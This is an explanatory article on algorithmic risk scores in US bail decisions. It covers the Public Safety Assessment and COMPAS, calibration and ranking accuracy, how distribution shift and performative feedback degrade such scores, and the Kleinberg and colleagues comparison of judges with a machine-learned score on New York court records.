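# Algorithmic risk scores in bail and criminal justice: how they compare with judges and how they fail when conditions change

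## How bail decisions are made and where risk scores enter

When police in the United States arrest someone and prosecutors file a charge, the case can take months to resolve. The law presumes the defendant innocent, but a judge has to decide whether they wait at home or in jail. Many courts now give the judge a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates the person's chance of missing court or being arrested again. It is computed from recorded facts such as age and past convictions. Some scores are sums that can be done by hand and others come from machine-learning models, but researchers call both "algorithms".

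Supporters hoped that scores would predict better than judges and lead to similar decisions in similar cases. Results have been mixed. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) blame shoddy construction. They call algorithms fragile because a few poor choices in building or deploying a tool can ruin it. A score can also be fragile because it is based on past cases, while crime, policing, law and court practice keep changing.

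### The hearing

A defendant must come before a judge within 24 to 48 hours of arrest. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the judge can typically release the person on a promise to return (release "on recognizance"), release them with conditions such as a location monitor, demand money as security, or refuse release. Defendants often post money bail through a bond company, which in California usually charges 10 percent of the bail amount and keeps the fee even if prosecutors never file charges, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). People who cannot pay often stay in jail until their case ends.

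Many people who are arrested are released before a judge sees them. A California sheriff can release someone on a signed promise to appear in court, and others pay a standard bail amount from a county list. The Judicial Council of California counted 403,339 releases from 521,564 bookings for new offences in the year to June 2025, excluding Los Angeles. Judges who had reviewed a risk report ordered about 67,000 of those releases, or one in six. Risk scores therefore play a part in a minority of releases, but many of the people in that group faced more serious charges and could not readily pay.

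Judges in most of the country must predict whether a defendant will come back to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime. Congress wrote danger to the community into federal bail law in 1984, and the Supreme Court upheld detention on that ground three years later. New York is the exception. Its statute, published by the New York State Senate, requires the court to determine whether the defendant "poses a risk of flight to avoid prosecution" and what control is necessary to secure their return. The state's highest court enforced that standard in 2025, ruling that a trial judge had erred by jailing a defendant without making that individual determination, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Reasons for Securing Order*.

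Officially, the purpose of bail in New York is to get defendants to return to court, so a judge there has no use for a score that predicts new crime. In practice, the distinction between securing a defendant's return and considering dangerousness is less clear. Vital City's *‘A Confusing Mess’*, an essay on the bail laws from a judge's perspective, contrasts New York with the 49 other states and the federal government, and complains that successive amendments let judges consider facts that concern dangerousness without changing the official purpose.

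### One defendant through the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest tool to follow because its makers publish all of its arithmetic. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, created it in 2013 using 1.5 million case records from nearly 300 jurisdictions. *Pretrial Readiness*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports the tool, reports that only about half of those records were usable. The others had incomplete data or involved people who had stayed in jail, for whom nobody could observe whether they would have returned to court if released (the problem of selective labels).

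The points below are for an invented defendant, a 21-year-old man arrested for shoplifting. He already has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date from last year. The points follow the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), and a dash means that the fact does not count toward that outcome.

| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
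|---|---|---|---|
| Age 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed court date | 0 | – | – |
| No past sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
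| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No violence flag** |

Separate conversion tables turn the totals into the results in the last row. Four points for failure to appear become a scaled score of 4, and seven points for new arrest become a 5. A violence flag needs at least four points in the last column. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to calculate the results with software, to avoid human error, and prohibits merging the three results into one. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* notes that the earlier tools built on data from several places all combined missed court and new crime in a single raw score, so a judge could not tell a defendant likely to miss court from one likely to reoffend.

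*How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, defines the outcome "failure to appear" as a missed hearing after which the court issued a warrant or something similar, so it can include both someone who overslept and someone who left the state. "New arrest" records what the police did, which may not match what the defendant did.

To turn scores into advice, a court needs a decision rule. For the PSA, this is a local grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of release. In the undated grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a 4 for failure to appear and a 5 for new arrest put the shoplifter at risk level 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. A violence flag would have raised him one level. If prosecutors had dropped his pending charge a week before the arrest, his new-arrest score would have fallen from 5 to 3 and his risk level from 4 to 3.

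Other places, such as Arizona, have different rules. Under instructions from the Arizona Judicial Branch, a violence flag or any of a list of serious charges can override the grid and lead directly to the maximum conditions if the judge releases the person. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that local officials add such exceptions because someone with no record will score very low even when facing a first-degree violent charge. The guide also excludes detention from the grid. Whether a judge may jail someone before trial is a legal matter that calls for a hearing, and the grid is supposed to be used only after the judge has chosen release.

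The judge then makes the final decision. Under the guide, judges are expected to weigh the charge, what the lawyers and any victims tell them, and the defendant's job, family and housing. The levels are "presumptive", meaning they are a starting point when there is no other information. Judges depart from them, and Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) found that such overrides were common in the 330 detention hearings they studied in one New Jersey courtroom.

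### COMPAS and machine learning

COMPAS, the best-known rival, is a commercial product that Northpointe, now Equivant, developed for several stages of the criminal process, including sentencing. It combines criminal records with answers to a long questionnaire and reports risk on a ten-point scale. The company has kept the formula secret, so a defendant cannot check a COMPAS score the way the shoplifter's lawyer could check the table above. According to *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020), development began in 1998, and COMPAS was first used outside a pilot in 2010. It became famous when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that it was biased against Black defendants.

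Machine-learning tools differ from both in how they arrive at their rule. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe two programs, a training algorithm and a prediction algorithm. The training algorithm takes thousands of old cases with known facts and outcomes, together with a measure of how bad each kind of error is, and searches for the rule that predicts best. The resulting prediction algorithm takes the facts of a new case and returns a probability. Ordinary regression also fits this description, but newer methods such as random forests and neural networks can find complicated patterns that no analyst specified in advance. For instance, a missed court date might matter a great deal at age 20 and hardly at all at 50, whereas a points table like the PSA's adds the same number at any age.

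A flexible enough rule will pick up accidents of the dataset it was trained on along with real patterns, which statisticians call overfitting, and will then do badly on new people. Developers guard against this by training the rule on one part of the data and testing it on another. This test measures how the rule does on unseen cases from the same source, but not how it would do in another county or ten years later.

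### How to tell whether a score is any good

Suppose judges release 100 defendants, each with a predicted chance of failing to appear, and the court then records who appears.

| Score group | Predicted chance of missing court | People | Missed court | Appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Medium | 20% | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| High | 60% | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| All | – | 100 | 20 | 80 |

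The base rate is the share of the whole group that had the outcome, here 20 percent. A score is calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates. This score is calibrated in every row, with actual rates of 10 percent (6 of 60), 20 percent (5 of 25), and 60 percent (9 of 15).

To act on the score, a court needs a threshold above which it treats people differently. If the threshold is between medium and high, the six people above it who appeared in court anyway are false positives, and the 11 people below it who missed court are false negatives. If the court lowers the threshold to include the medium group, false negatives fall from 11 to 6 and false positives rise from 6 to 26. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a needless stay in jail is compared with a missed hearing, and statistics cannot determine that.

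Ranking accuracy, usually written AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed court is in a higher-risk group than a randomly chosen person who appeared, with ties counted as half. The 20 people who missed court and the 80 who appeared form 1,600 possible pairs. The person who missed court is in the higher-risk group in 936 of these pairs, and the two people share a group in 478. The AUC is therefore (936 + 239) ÷ 1,600, or about 0.73. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

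A risk score can still rank people correctly after its predicted probabilities become wrong. For example, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research says court-date reminders improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent. If a court began sending reminders and missed dates halved in every risk group, the high group would still be the riskiest, but a person scored at 60 percent would have a 30 percent chance of missing court. The PSA partly avoids this problem by reporting a position on a scale instead of a percentage. Where its developers built and tested it, a score of 1 corresponded to a success rate of about 90 percent. According to the same guide, a county adopting the tool cannot know what a 1 means locally until it has analysed its own cases.

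### From parole tables to county courts

Statistical prediction in criminal justice is about a century old. In the 1920s the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess counted favourable and unfavourable facts about men on parole in Illinois and tabulated how often men with similar counts failed on parole. Prediction reached bail in 1961, when the Manhattan Bail Project began sending interviewers to ask people under arrest in New York about their jobs, families and addresses. The project recommended release without money bail for those with strong local ties. Other programs across the country, most of them small, copied its point scale. Pretrial tools spread much more widely after 2010. Kentucky adopted the PSA in 2013 and New Jersey did so in 2017. By about 2018, according to a count cited by Faddoul and colleagues, more than 60 jurisdictions with a quarter of the US population had a pretrial tool.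 Unlike the Manhattan scale, the PSA uses no information about family or work and requires no interview.

Opposition to risk scores grew as their use spread. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted the tools, began opposing them, saying that their data reflect structural racism. *Pretrial Justice Institute Reverses Course, Now Opposes Use of Risk Assessments* (2020), a post on a bail-industry blog with an obvious stake in the reversal, reports that a spokesperson cited New Jersey, where the jail population had stayed about half Black. Later that year California's voters struck down a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment.

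The tools still spread in California, where all 58 trial courts now use one, the Judicial Council of California reported in April 2026. Pretrial agencies there produced 191,381 risk reports in a year. Thirty-seven counties use the PSA or are moving to it. Ten use Ohio's points-based tool, ten use Virginia's, and San Diego uses its own. Counties that chose the PSA said it needs no interview and saves staff time, which are sensible reasons for a busy office but not evidence of accuracy.

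Adoption also continues elsewhere. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many individual counties. Thirteen New Mexico counties and Oklahoma County joined in 2025, and Guilford County, North Carolina, joined in 2026. The only count across tools is an undated one on a campaign website, *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, which found 11 states using one of four common tools statewide, plus 178 counties in other states.

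There is much less evidence of places abandoning tools. The PSA list gives the year of adoption but has no column for withdrawal. It also sometimes conflicts with other records. It lists Inyo County as a PSA user since 2025, while California's 2026 report lists the county as using the Virginia tool. The clearest documented case of abandonment is COMPAS in Californian bail decisions. Counties named it among their tools in a 2015 survey cited by Faddoul and colleagues, but no county in the state lists it now.

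Bail law can change while a court keeps using the same risk score. Illinois ended money bail in September 2023 and sharply restricted who can be held before trial. In the law's first year, average jail populations fell by 14 percent in Cook and other urban counties and by 25 percent in rural ones. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) found that they had rebounded by July 2025 but were still down statewide. Cook County, which contains Chicago, appears on the PSA list with an adoption date of 2015. Any judge there who still consults the score is applying it to a different mix of released defendants, under rules that did not exist when its makers chose the point values.

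## Theory: why a rule learned from the past can fail when conditions change

Illinois changed its bail law on a known date, so anyone using an older risk score there had reason to check whether it still worked. Most changes are less obvious, such as when police start writing citations where they used to make arrests, a court begins sending text reminders, or a county closes the bus route that served the courthouse. Some of these changes leave a score usable. Others make its percentages wrong but don't affect its ranking of defendants, and the worst make both the percentages and the ranking wrong.

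Let X be the recorded facts about a defendant, and let Y be 1 if they miss court and 0 if they appear. A risk score estimates P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome among people who share those facts. Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, use this notation for 300,000 people at arraignment. The training data show what P(Y|X) was in the years they cover, so a court that uses the score later assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed.

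Let X be the recorded facts about a defendant and Y the outcome, such as whether the defendant misses court. Statisticians factor their joint distribution, P(X,Y), in two ways. One multiplies P(X), the mix of defendants, by P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the facts. The other multiplies P(Y), the base rate, by P(X|Y), the distribution of facts among people with each outcome. Distribution shift means any change in P(X,Y), and its effect on a score depends on which of these factors changed.

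### A different mix of defendants

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 released defendants, the county opens a diversion program that removes ten typical members of the high group.

| Score group | Predicted chance of missing court | People before | People after | Missed court after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| Medium | 20% | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| High | 60% | 15 | 5 | 3 |
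| All | – | 100 | 90 | 14 |

The score is still calibrated in every row, but its ranking accuracy (AUC) drops from 0.73 to 0.66 because the court now sees fewer of the high-risk people who were easy to tell apart from the rest. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains the general rule. Calibration depends on how outcomes are distributed among people with the same facts, so a new mix of facts does not change it. A new mix does usually change ranking accuracy, which depends on how the facts are distributed among people with the same outcome. A county that saw the AUC fall might conclude that its score had got worse, even though every prediction was as good as before.

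This kind of change, called covariate shift, is harmless only if the score was already right. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, notes that an imperfect model can do worse when the mix of cases changes. If a score is badly wrong about a small group, those errors have little effect on its overall accuracy until the group grows.

The recorded facts also have to capture whatever changed the mix of defendants. Suppose a sheriff begins releasing people with steady jobs before they see a judge, and the score doesn't account for employment. The remaining defendants will be riskier than their scores imply, because people without steady jobs now make up more of every score group. Berk and Kuchibhotla give an example of how demanding this requirement is. Their method of adjusting for differences between Black and White defendants requires that a 26-year-old Black man with a college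 degree and two prior arrests have the same chance of another arrest as a White man of the same age, education and arrest history. They call that equivalence implausible.

### A lower base rate

Reminders are a well-tested way to reduce missed court dates. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 5,709 public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California, to get text reminders or none. Courts issued warrants for missed dates against 12.1 percent of the clients without reminders and 9.7 percent of those with them.

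A court that knows its new base rate can correct an older score with Bayes' theorem. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of missing court divided by the probability of appearing. If π is the base rate, then for a person with facts X:

odds of missing court = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [π / (1−π)]

The first bracket compares how common those facts are among people who miss court with how common they are among people who appear. Assume that the distribution of X within each of these two outcome groups stays the same. Then only the second bracket changes, and if the new base rate is π′:

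new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1−π′)] / [π / (1−π)]

Tasche's *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (2025) credits the formula to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and notes that a version for logistic regression goes back at least to 1979.

If the base rate falls from 30 to 15 percent, the base-rate odds fall from 0.43 (0.30/0.70) to 0.18 (0.15/0.85), so everyone's odds shrink to 0.41 times their old value. A person with a score of 49 percent had odds of 0.96 and now has odds of 0.40, a probability of about 28 percent.

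Now suppose that the court's decision rule recommends detention at a predicted risk of 35 percent or more, and nobody has corrected the scores.

| Old score | Actual risk now | Does the rule recommend detention? | Is the actual risk at least 35%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | No | No |
| 35% | 18% | Yes | No |
| 49% | 28% | Yes | No |
| 57% | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 49% | Yes | Yes |

By the court's own standard, the rule is now wrong about everyone with an old score between 35 and just under 57 percent. The ranking is unchanged, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number keeps them in the same order. Tasche shows that the AUC also stays the same, so an analyst who checked only the AUC would miss the errors.

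Reminders do not quite satisfy the correction's assumption, because they turn some people who would have missed court into people who appear. Those who appear then look a little more like absentees on paper. The effect on scores can be large. When missed dates halved in every risk group in the earlier reminder example, the base rate fell to 10 percent and a 60 percent risk fell to 30 percent, but the formula would have given 40 percent. Both answers are consistent with the new base rate, which illustrates Tasche's general point that a base rate alone does not determine how to adjust individual scores.

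The AUC is a partial check on the assumption, because it must stay constant if the assumption holds. A change in the AUC therefore rules the assumption out. In the halving example, the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.71. In the diversion example, it fell further and the base rate fell from 20 to 16 percent, although every score was still correct. Applying the formula there would have lowered a correct score of 60 percent to 52.5 percent.

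Under van Amsterdam's framework, a pure base-rate shift should be unusual in bail. Such shifts arise naturally in diagnosis, where a disease causes symptoms and can become more or less common without those symptoms changing. Predicting who will miss court is closer to prognosis, where the outcome follows the recorded facts and the natural change is in the mix of people. Van Amsterdam re-analysed published checks of heart-disease models and found that, as the theory predicts, ranking accuracy in new settings varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. But only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, so the comparison is weak evidence.

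### When the facts stop predicting the same thing

The most damaging change is in P(Y|X), when particular facts become more or less predictive. Suppose a score uses two facts, a pending charge and a previous missed court date. A defendant with neither has a 10 percent chance of missing court, or odds of 1 to 9. A pending charge doubles the odds, and a previous missed date multiplies them by four. The court then starts a program that phones people with a missed date on their record and arranges transport for them. Afterwards a previous missed date multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

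| Recorded facts | Old score | Actual risk now |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Pending charge only | 18% | 18% |
| Previous missed date only | 31% | 14% |
| Both | 47% | 25% |

The old score places a person with only a previous missed date above a person with only a pending charge, but the true order is now the reverse. With 100 people in each row, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.59. Rebuilding the score would raise it only to 0.61, because the program has removed much of the difference in risk between people. The percentages are a bigger problem. The old score gives the third group more than twice its true risk but is still right about the first two, so multiplying every percentage by the same number would not correct them.

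*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of drift in Chicago. The links between risk factors and arrest differed between people born in different years, so correcting for the overall trend was not enough.

### When the record changes and the conduct does not

Leaving wrongful arrests aside, a person is arrested again only if they commit an offence and the police respond. For defendants with facts X, the chance of an arrest is roughly the chance of an offence multiplied by the chance that an offence leads to arrest. A score trained on arrests estimates this product and cannot separate the two chances.

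*The Impact of Fear on Police Behavior and Public Safety* (Cho, Gonçalves and Weisburst, 2023) reports that after an officer died on duty, that officer's colleagues made fewer arrests for one to two months, while crime did not rise on average. A risk score used in such a city would overpredict arrests during those months even if defendants behaved as before, because each offence would be less likely to lead to an arrest. Arrests fell most for low-level offences, so the score would overstate arrest risk most for defendants whose likely offences were minor. This could also change how defendants rank by risk, whereas an even fall in arrests would have left the ranking the same.

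Courts can also change the recorded rate of failure to appear. If judges began to forgive a first absence instead of issuing a warrant, the failures that the Public Safety Assessment counts would drop with no change in attendance. In the data, this would look like a successful reminder program. An analyst who adjusted the score to fit the new records would accurately forecast how often judges issue warrants, not how often defendants miss court, which is what most people think the score measures.

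### Changes that the decisions cause

A risk score can itself change conditions, because it influences who goes to jail, and jail changes people's lives. DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (2025), in *Locked up and awaiting trial*, studied defendants who spent a week or more in pretrial detention and found strong evidence that it made them more likely to miss court and to be arrested again. In Bogotá, by contrast, Jaramillo and Mejía, in *Pretrial Detention and Recidivism in a High-Crime Environment*, used the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges and found that detention lowered the chance of rearrest by 9 percentage points. In either case, a score trained under one detention policy is based on behavior that the policy influenced.

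Detention can also raise a person's later risk scores. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, cites Philadelphia research in which pretrial detention raised conviction rates, and a conviction adds points to a person's score at the next arrest. Laufer models this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each assessment draws a ball at random, where blue means "high risk", and returns it with another of the same colour. One high-risk result raises the chance of the next from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4. Early draws matter most, and two people who start with identical chances of a high-risk result can end up with permanently different ones. A conventional validation study would miss this because it compares scores with outcomes only once. However, the model assumes that each high-risk label makes the next more likely, so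 it shows what would follow from that assumption but does not measure how strong the effect is in any court.

Release decisions also determine which outcomes enter the next training set. This problem is called selective labels, and *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) examines it under another name. For example, a judge might see 100 defendants with identical records and release the 50 who have a relative in the courtroom promising to drive them to the next hearing. Five of those 50, or 10 percent, miss court. Of the 50 who are detained, 20 would have missed court if released. A model trained on the released defendants will assign a 10 percent risk to everyone with that record, although the true figure for the whole group is 25 percent. If the court later trusts the model and releases all such defendants, more of them will miss court than the model predicted.

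A detention threshold makes the gap in the data permanent if judges always follow it. In the example with the falling base rate, the uncorrected rule recommends detaining people whose actual risk has dropped to between 18 and 35 percent. If none of them are released, the court never records the appearances that would show the rule overestimates their risk.

### What retraining can and cannot fix

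An obvious response is to retrain the model regularly on fresh data, but when the model is changing that data, retraining may never produce a stable model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when it does in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome, an idea that *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces to work on economic forecasting in the 1920s.

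Suppose a court predicts that a fraction θ of a group of defendants will miss court, and offers help in proportion to that prediction, so that the actual rate is 0.40 − 0.5θ. The first model predicts 40 percent, the rate before any help existed. The court therefore gives a lot of help, and only 20 percent miss court. Analysts retrain the model, which now predicts 20 percent, so the court cuts back on help and 30 percent miss court. Later rounds give 25 percent and 27.5 percent, and the rate approaches 26.7 percent, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that predicts this rate performatively stable, because retraining it on the data that result from its use returns the same model.

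In general, write D(θ) for the distribution of facts and outcomes that arises when a court uses a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining picks the parameters with the smallest average loss (a measure of error) on data from the previous model's distribution:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss over D(θ(t))

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

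- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards everywhere by at least an amount γ, so that it has one clear minimum.
- The population does not respond too strongly. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε, measured by how much probability has to move and how far, and ε is smaller than γ/β.

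Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. In the example, the loss is squared error, β and γ are both 2, and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round. All of the conditions are needed, because for each one there is a case in which dropping it keeps the model from ever settling.

The third condition is hard to meet given how courts use scores. A decision rule with a threshold treats people just above the line differently from people just below it, so a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in outcomes. Suppose a court drives people to their hearings if their predicted risk of missing court is above 50 percent. Suppose also that everyone it drives appears and everyone else misses court. If the model predicts a risk of 0, nobody gets a ride and everyone misses court. The retrained model then predicts 100 percent, so everyone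 gets a ride and appears. The next model predicts 0 again, and the cycle repeats forever because no stable model exists. This example is extreme, but Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to a real jump of this type in Wisconsin schools, where students' chances of graduating changed abruptly at the cut-off score for extra help.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by using a random mixture of models instead of a single one. Their result applies to any training method with "no regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a court keeps the model from every round and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture is approximately stable however people respond to the predictions, and the approximation improves with more rounds. In the driving example, retraining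 on all past data rather than only the latest batch is enough. The predictions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach one half, and people get rides about half the time. The method would be hard to defend in a courtroom, because a random draw could lead to different treatment for two defendants with the same record.

A stable model predicts accurately under the decisions that the court makes with it, but those decisions may be bad. Suppose high scores lead to daily check-ins during working hours, which make people lose their jobs and miss more hearings. The retrained model would predict those missed hearings correctly, but its data would not show that lighter conditions could have prevented them. Choosing the model with the lowest error does not ensure good decisions either. In the example that settled at 26.7 percent, the model with the lowest overall error would predict 32.5 percent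 for a group that then misses court 23.75 percent of the time. It overstates the risk because a higher prediction brings more help, and outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone appears.

None of these theorems deals with a new bail law or a fall in crime. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data, which rules out any change from outside. They also assume that the analyst sees everyone's outcome, which is untrue wherever judges detain people. The theory therefore covers only one cause of distribution shift, while several operate at once in a real court. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should treat a score as a policy intervention and study the decisions and outcomes that follow from it, instead of judging it on predictive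 accuracy alone.

### Do judges escape the problem?

Judges learned from past cases too. A judge who treats a previous missed court date as a bad sign is relying on an informal estimate of P(Y|X), and a new program that drives people to court makes that estimate as outdated as the score's. But a judge who hears about the program can discount old absences the next day, before any data exist. Judges also see facts that no one records, such as a relative's presence in the courtroom.

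Learning from experience is harder. Suppose the rate of missed dates in a judge's courtroom falls from 30 to 15 percent. Out of 50 released defendants, about 15 would miss court before the change and seven or eight after it, a difference that a careful person keeping a tally would probably notice. If the change affects only one defendant in 20, the judge would have to release about 1,000 defendants to see 50 who are affected. A drop like the one in Santa Clara would mean about six missed dates in 50 before the reminders and five after, a difference too small for any judge to detect from the bench.

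Few judges are likely to keep such a tally, and the feedback they get is one-sided. A released defendant who commits a serious crime may end up in the newspaper, whereas one who returns to court may do so in front of a different judge. Judges also never find out which of the people they detained would have come back, and the training data lacks this information too. A judge who is too strict with some group therefore gets little evidence of it.

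Judges differ from one another, so they may not all err in the same direction, while an outdated score repeats the same mistake in every courtroom that uses it. But a score of 49 percent is a written forecast that a clerk can compare with what happened. Judges rarely state a probability, so it is much harder to tell when their predictions have become outdated.

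## Judges and algorithms compared on past court records

Courts record whom judges release and whether those people return to court. Researchers can use these records to study whether decisions based on a risk score would have been better. The most influential attempt is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), which a journal published in revised form in 2018. Its five authors include Ludwig and Mullainathan, who later wrote about fragile algorithms.

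### The New York data

The study covers 758,027 arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, all of which led to a pretrial release hearing. About 74 percent of the defendants were released before trial. Of those, 15 percent missed a court date and 26 percent were arrested again. The main score predicts only missed court dates, because New York judges are not allowed to consider the risk of new crime.

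Kleinberg and colleagues built the score from gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs were facts a judge would have at the hearing, mainly age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The researchers trained the score on 221,876 cases and tested it on another 110,938. They also set aside 203,338 cases until publication so that they could not tune the method to improve the final result.

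The flexible method helped most at the top of the risk scale. Among the released defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, 56 percent missed court. Ordinary logistic regression picked a different 1 percent, of whom 46 percent missed court. For the riskiest quarter, the rates were almost equal, at 30 percent for the flexible method and 28 percent for logistic regression.

Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the score ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. These releases may not have been mistakes, because a judge could expect a defendant to miss court and still think jail was too harsh. Judges could also have used unrecorded facts to pick out the safer half. The score predicted that 63 percent of the whole group would miss court, and 56 percent of those released did, so judges may have picked out somewhat safer defendants, though the ones they released were still high-risk.

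### Adding detentions: the contraction test

Selective labels make it hard to compare a judge's decisions with a score's when the score recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, because the records can't show whether that person would have missed court. This problem doesn't arise when the score recommends jailing someone whom the judge released, since the records show whether that person missed court, which jail would have prevented. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore began with a test that only adds detentions, which they call contraction because it shrinks the group of released defendants.

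The test requires lenient and strict judges who see similar defendants. In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. The researchers compared judges within 577 combinations of borough, date and weekday that had at least five judges each. They combined the recorded facts about defendants into a risk index and found that it was no more closely related to the judges' leniency than random shuffling would produce.

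Suppose that a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The test then goes as follows:

1. Rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by their risk scores.
2. Detain the ten with the highest scores, which leaves 80 released, the same number as the strict judge.
3. Look up what those ten did. Suppose that six of them missed court.
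4. Subtract those six from the lenient judge's 18, which leaves 12 missed dates, and compare this with the strict judge's 14.

The strict judge's ten extra detentions prevented four missed court dates, while ten based on the score would have prevented six. The outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all ten people who would be jailed under the score.

Kleinberg and colleagues divided New York's judges into five equal groups by leniency and compared each stricter group with the most lenient one. "Riskiest first" in this table means detaining additional defendants in order of their risk score, from highest to lowest.

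| Group of judges | Extra detention (percentage points) | Fall in missed court under the judges | Fall with the same extra detention, riskiest first | Extra detention needed to match the judges, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest | 22.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

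In every row, the score would have matched the judges' reduction in missed court appearances with about half the extra detention or less. This suggests that judges misjudge who is riskiest, rather than ranking defendants correctly and tolerating a lot of risk. If judges ranked defendants correctly, stricter judges would jail the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release. The second group could have made all of its extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from there.

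One possible flaw is that the lenient judges might be unusually good at spotting risky defendants. They would then have jailed people with warning signs that don't appear in the records, and those they released would be safer than their records suggest. A score trained only on those released defendants would predict too few missed court dates among people whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a score and found that its predictions matched the actual outcomes for that group.

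The best results in this test come from combining a lenient judge with a score, since all of the lenient judge's own detentions stay in place. The test is therefore good evidence for warning judges when they are about to release someone very risky. In the researchers' simulation, a warning system that raised the detention rate by one percentage point would cut missed court appearances by nearly 5 percent. The test does not show whether a score could be used to safely release people whom even lenient judges jail.

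### Re-ranking everyone

To study releases as well, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a rule that ignores the judges' choices, ranks all defendants by predicted risk, and detains from the top down. They call this re-ranking. These are the results for every 1,000 defendants:

| Who decides | Jailed before trial | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Score, with the same number jailed | 264 | 85 |
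| Score, with the same number missing court | 153 | 113 |

Using the score would cut missed court appearances by 24.7 percent without increasing detention, or cut detention by 41.9 percent without increasing missed appearances. The score also did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads.

This simulation depends partly on guesswork. If the score would release someone the judge had released, the researchers used what the person actually did. If the score would release someone the judge had jailed, they imputed the outcome, or estimated it from released defendants with similar records. They used a separate part of the data for this so the score would not be graded against its own training cases.

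Imputation is inaccurate if judges make good use of facts missing from the data, such as a relative's promise to drive the defendant to court. If courts used a score to release people whom these judges jail, the results would be worse than the simulation predicts.

The researchers limited this problem partly by breaking the re-ranking into a series of swaps, each of which jails one person and releases another. Most of the improvement came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes are therefore on record.

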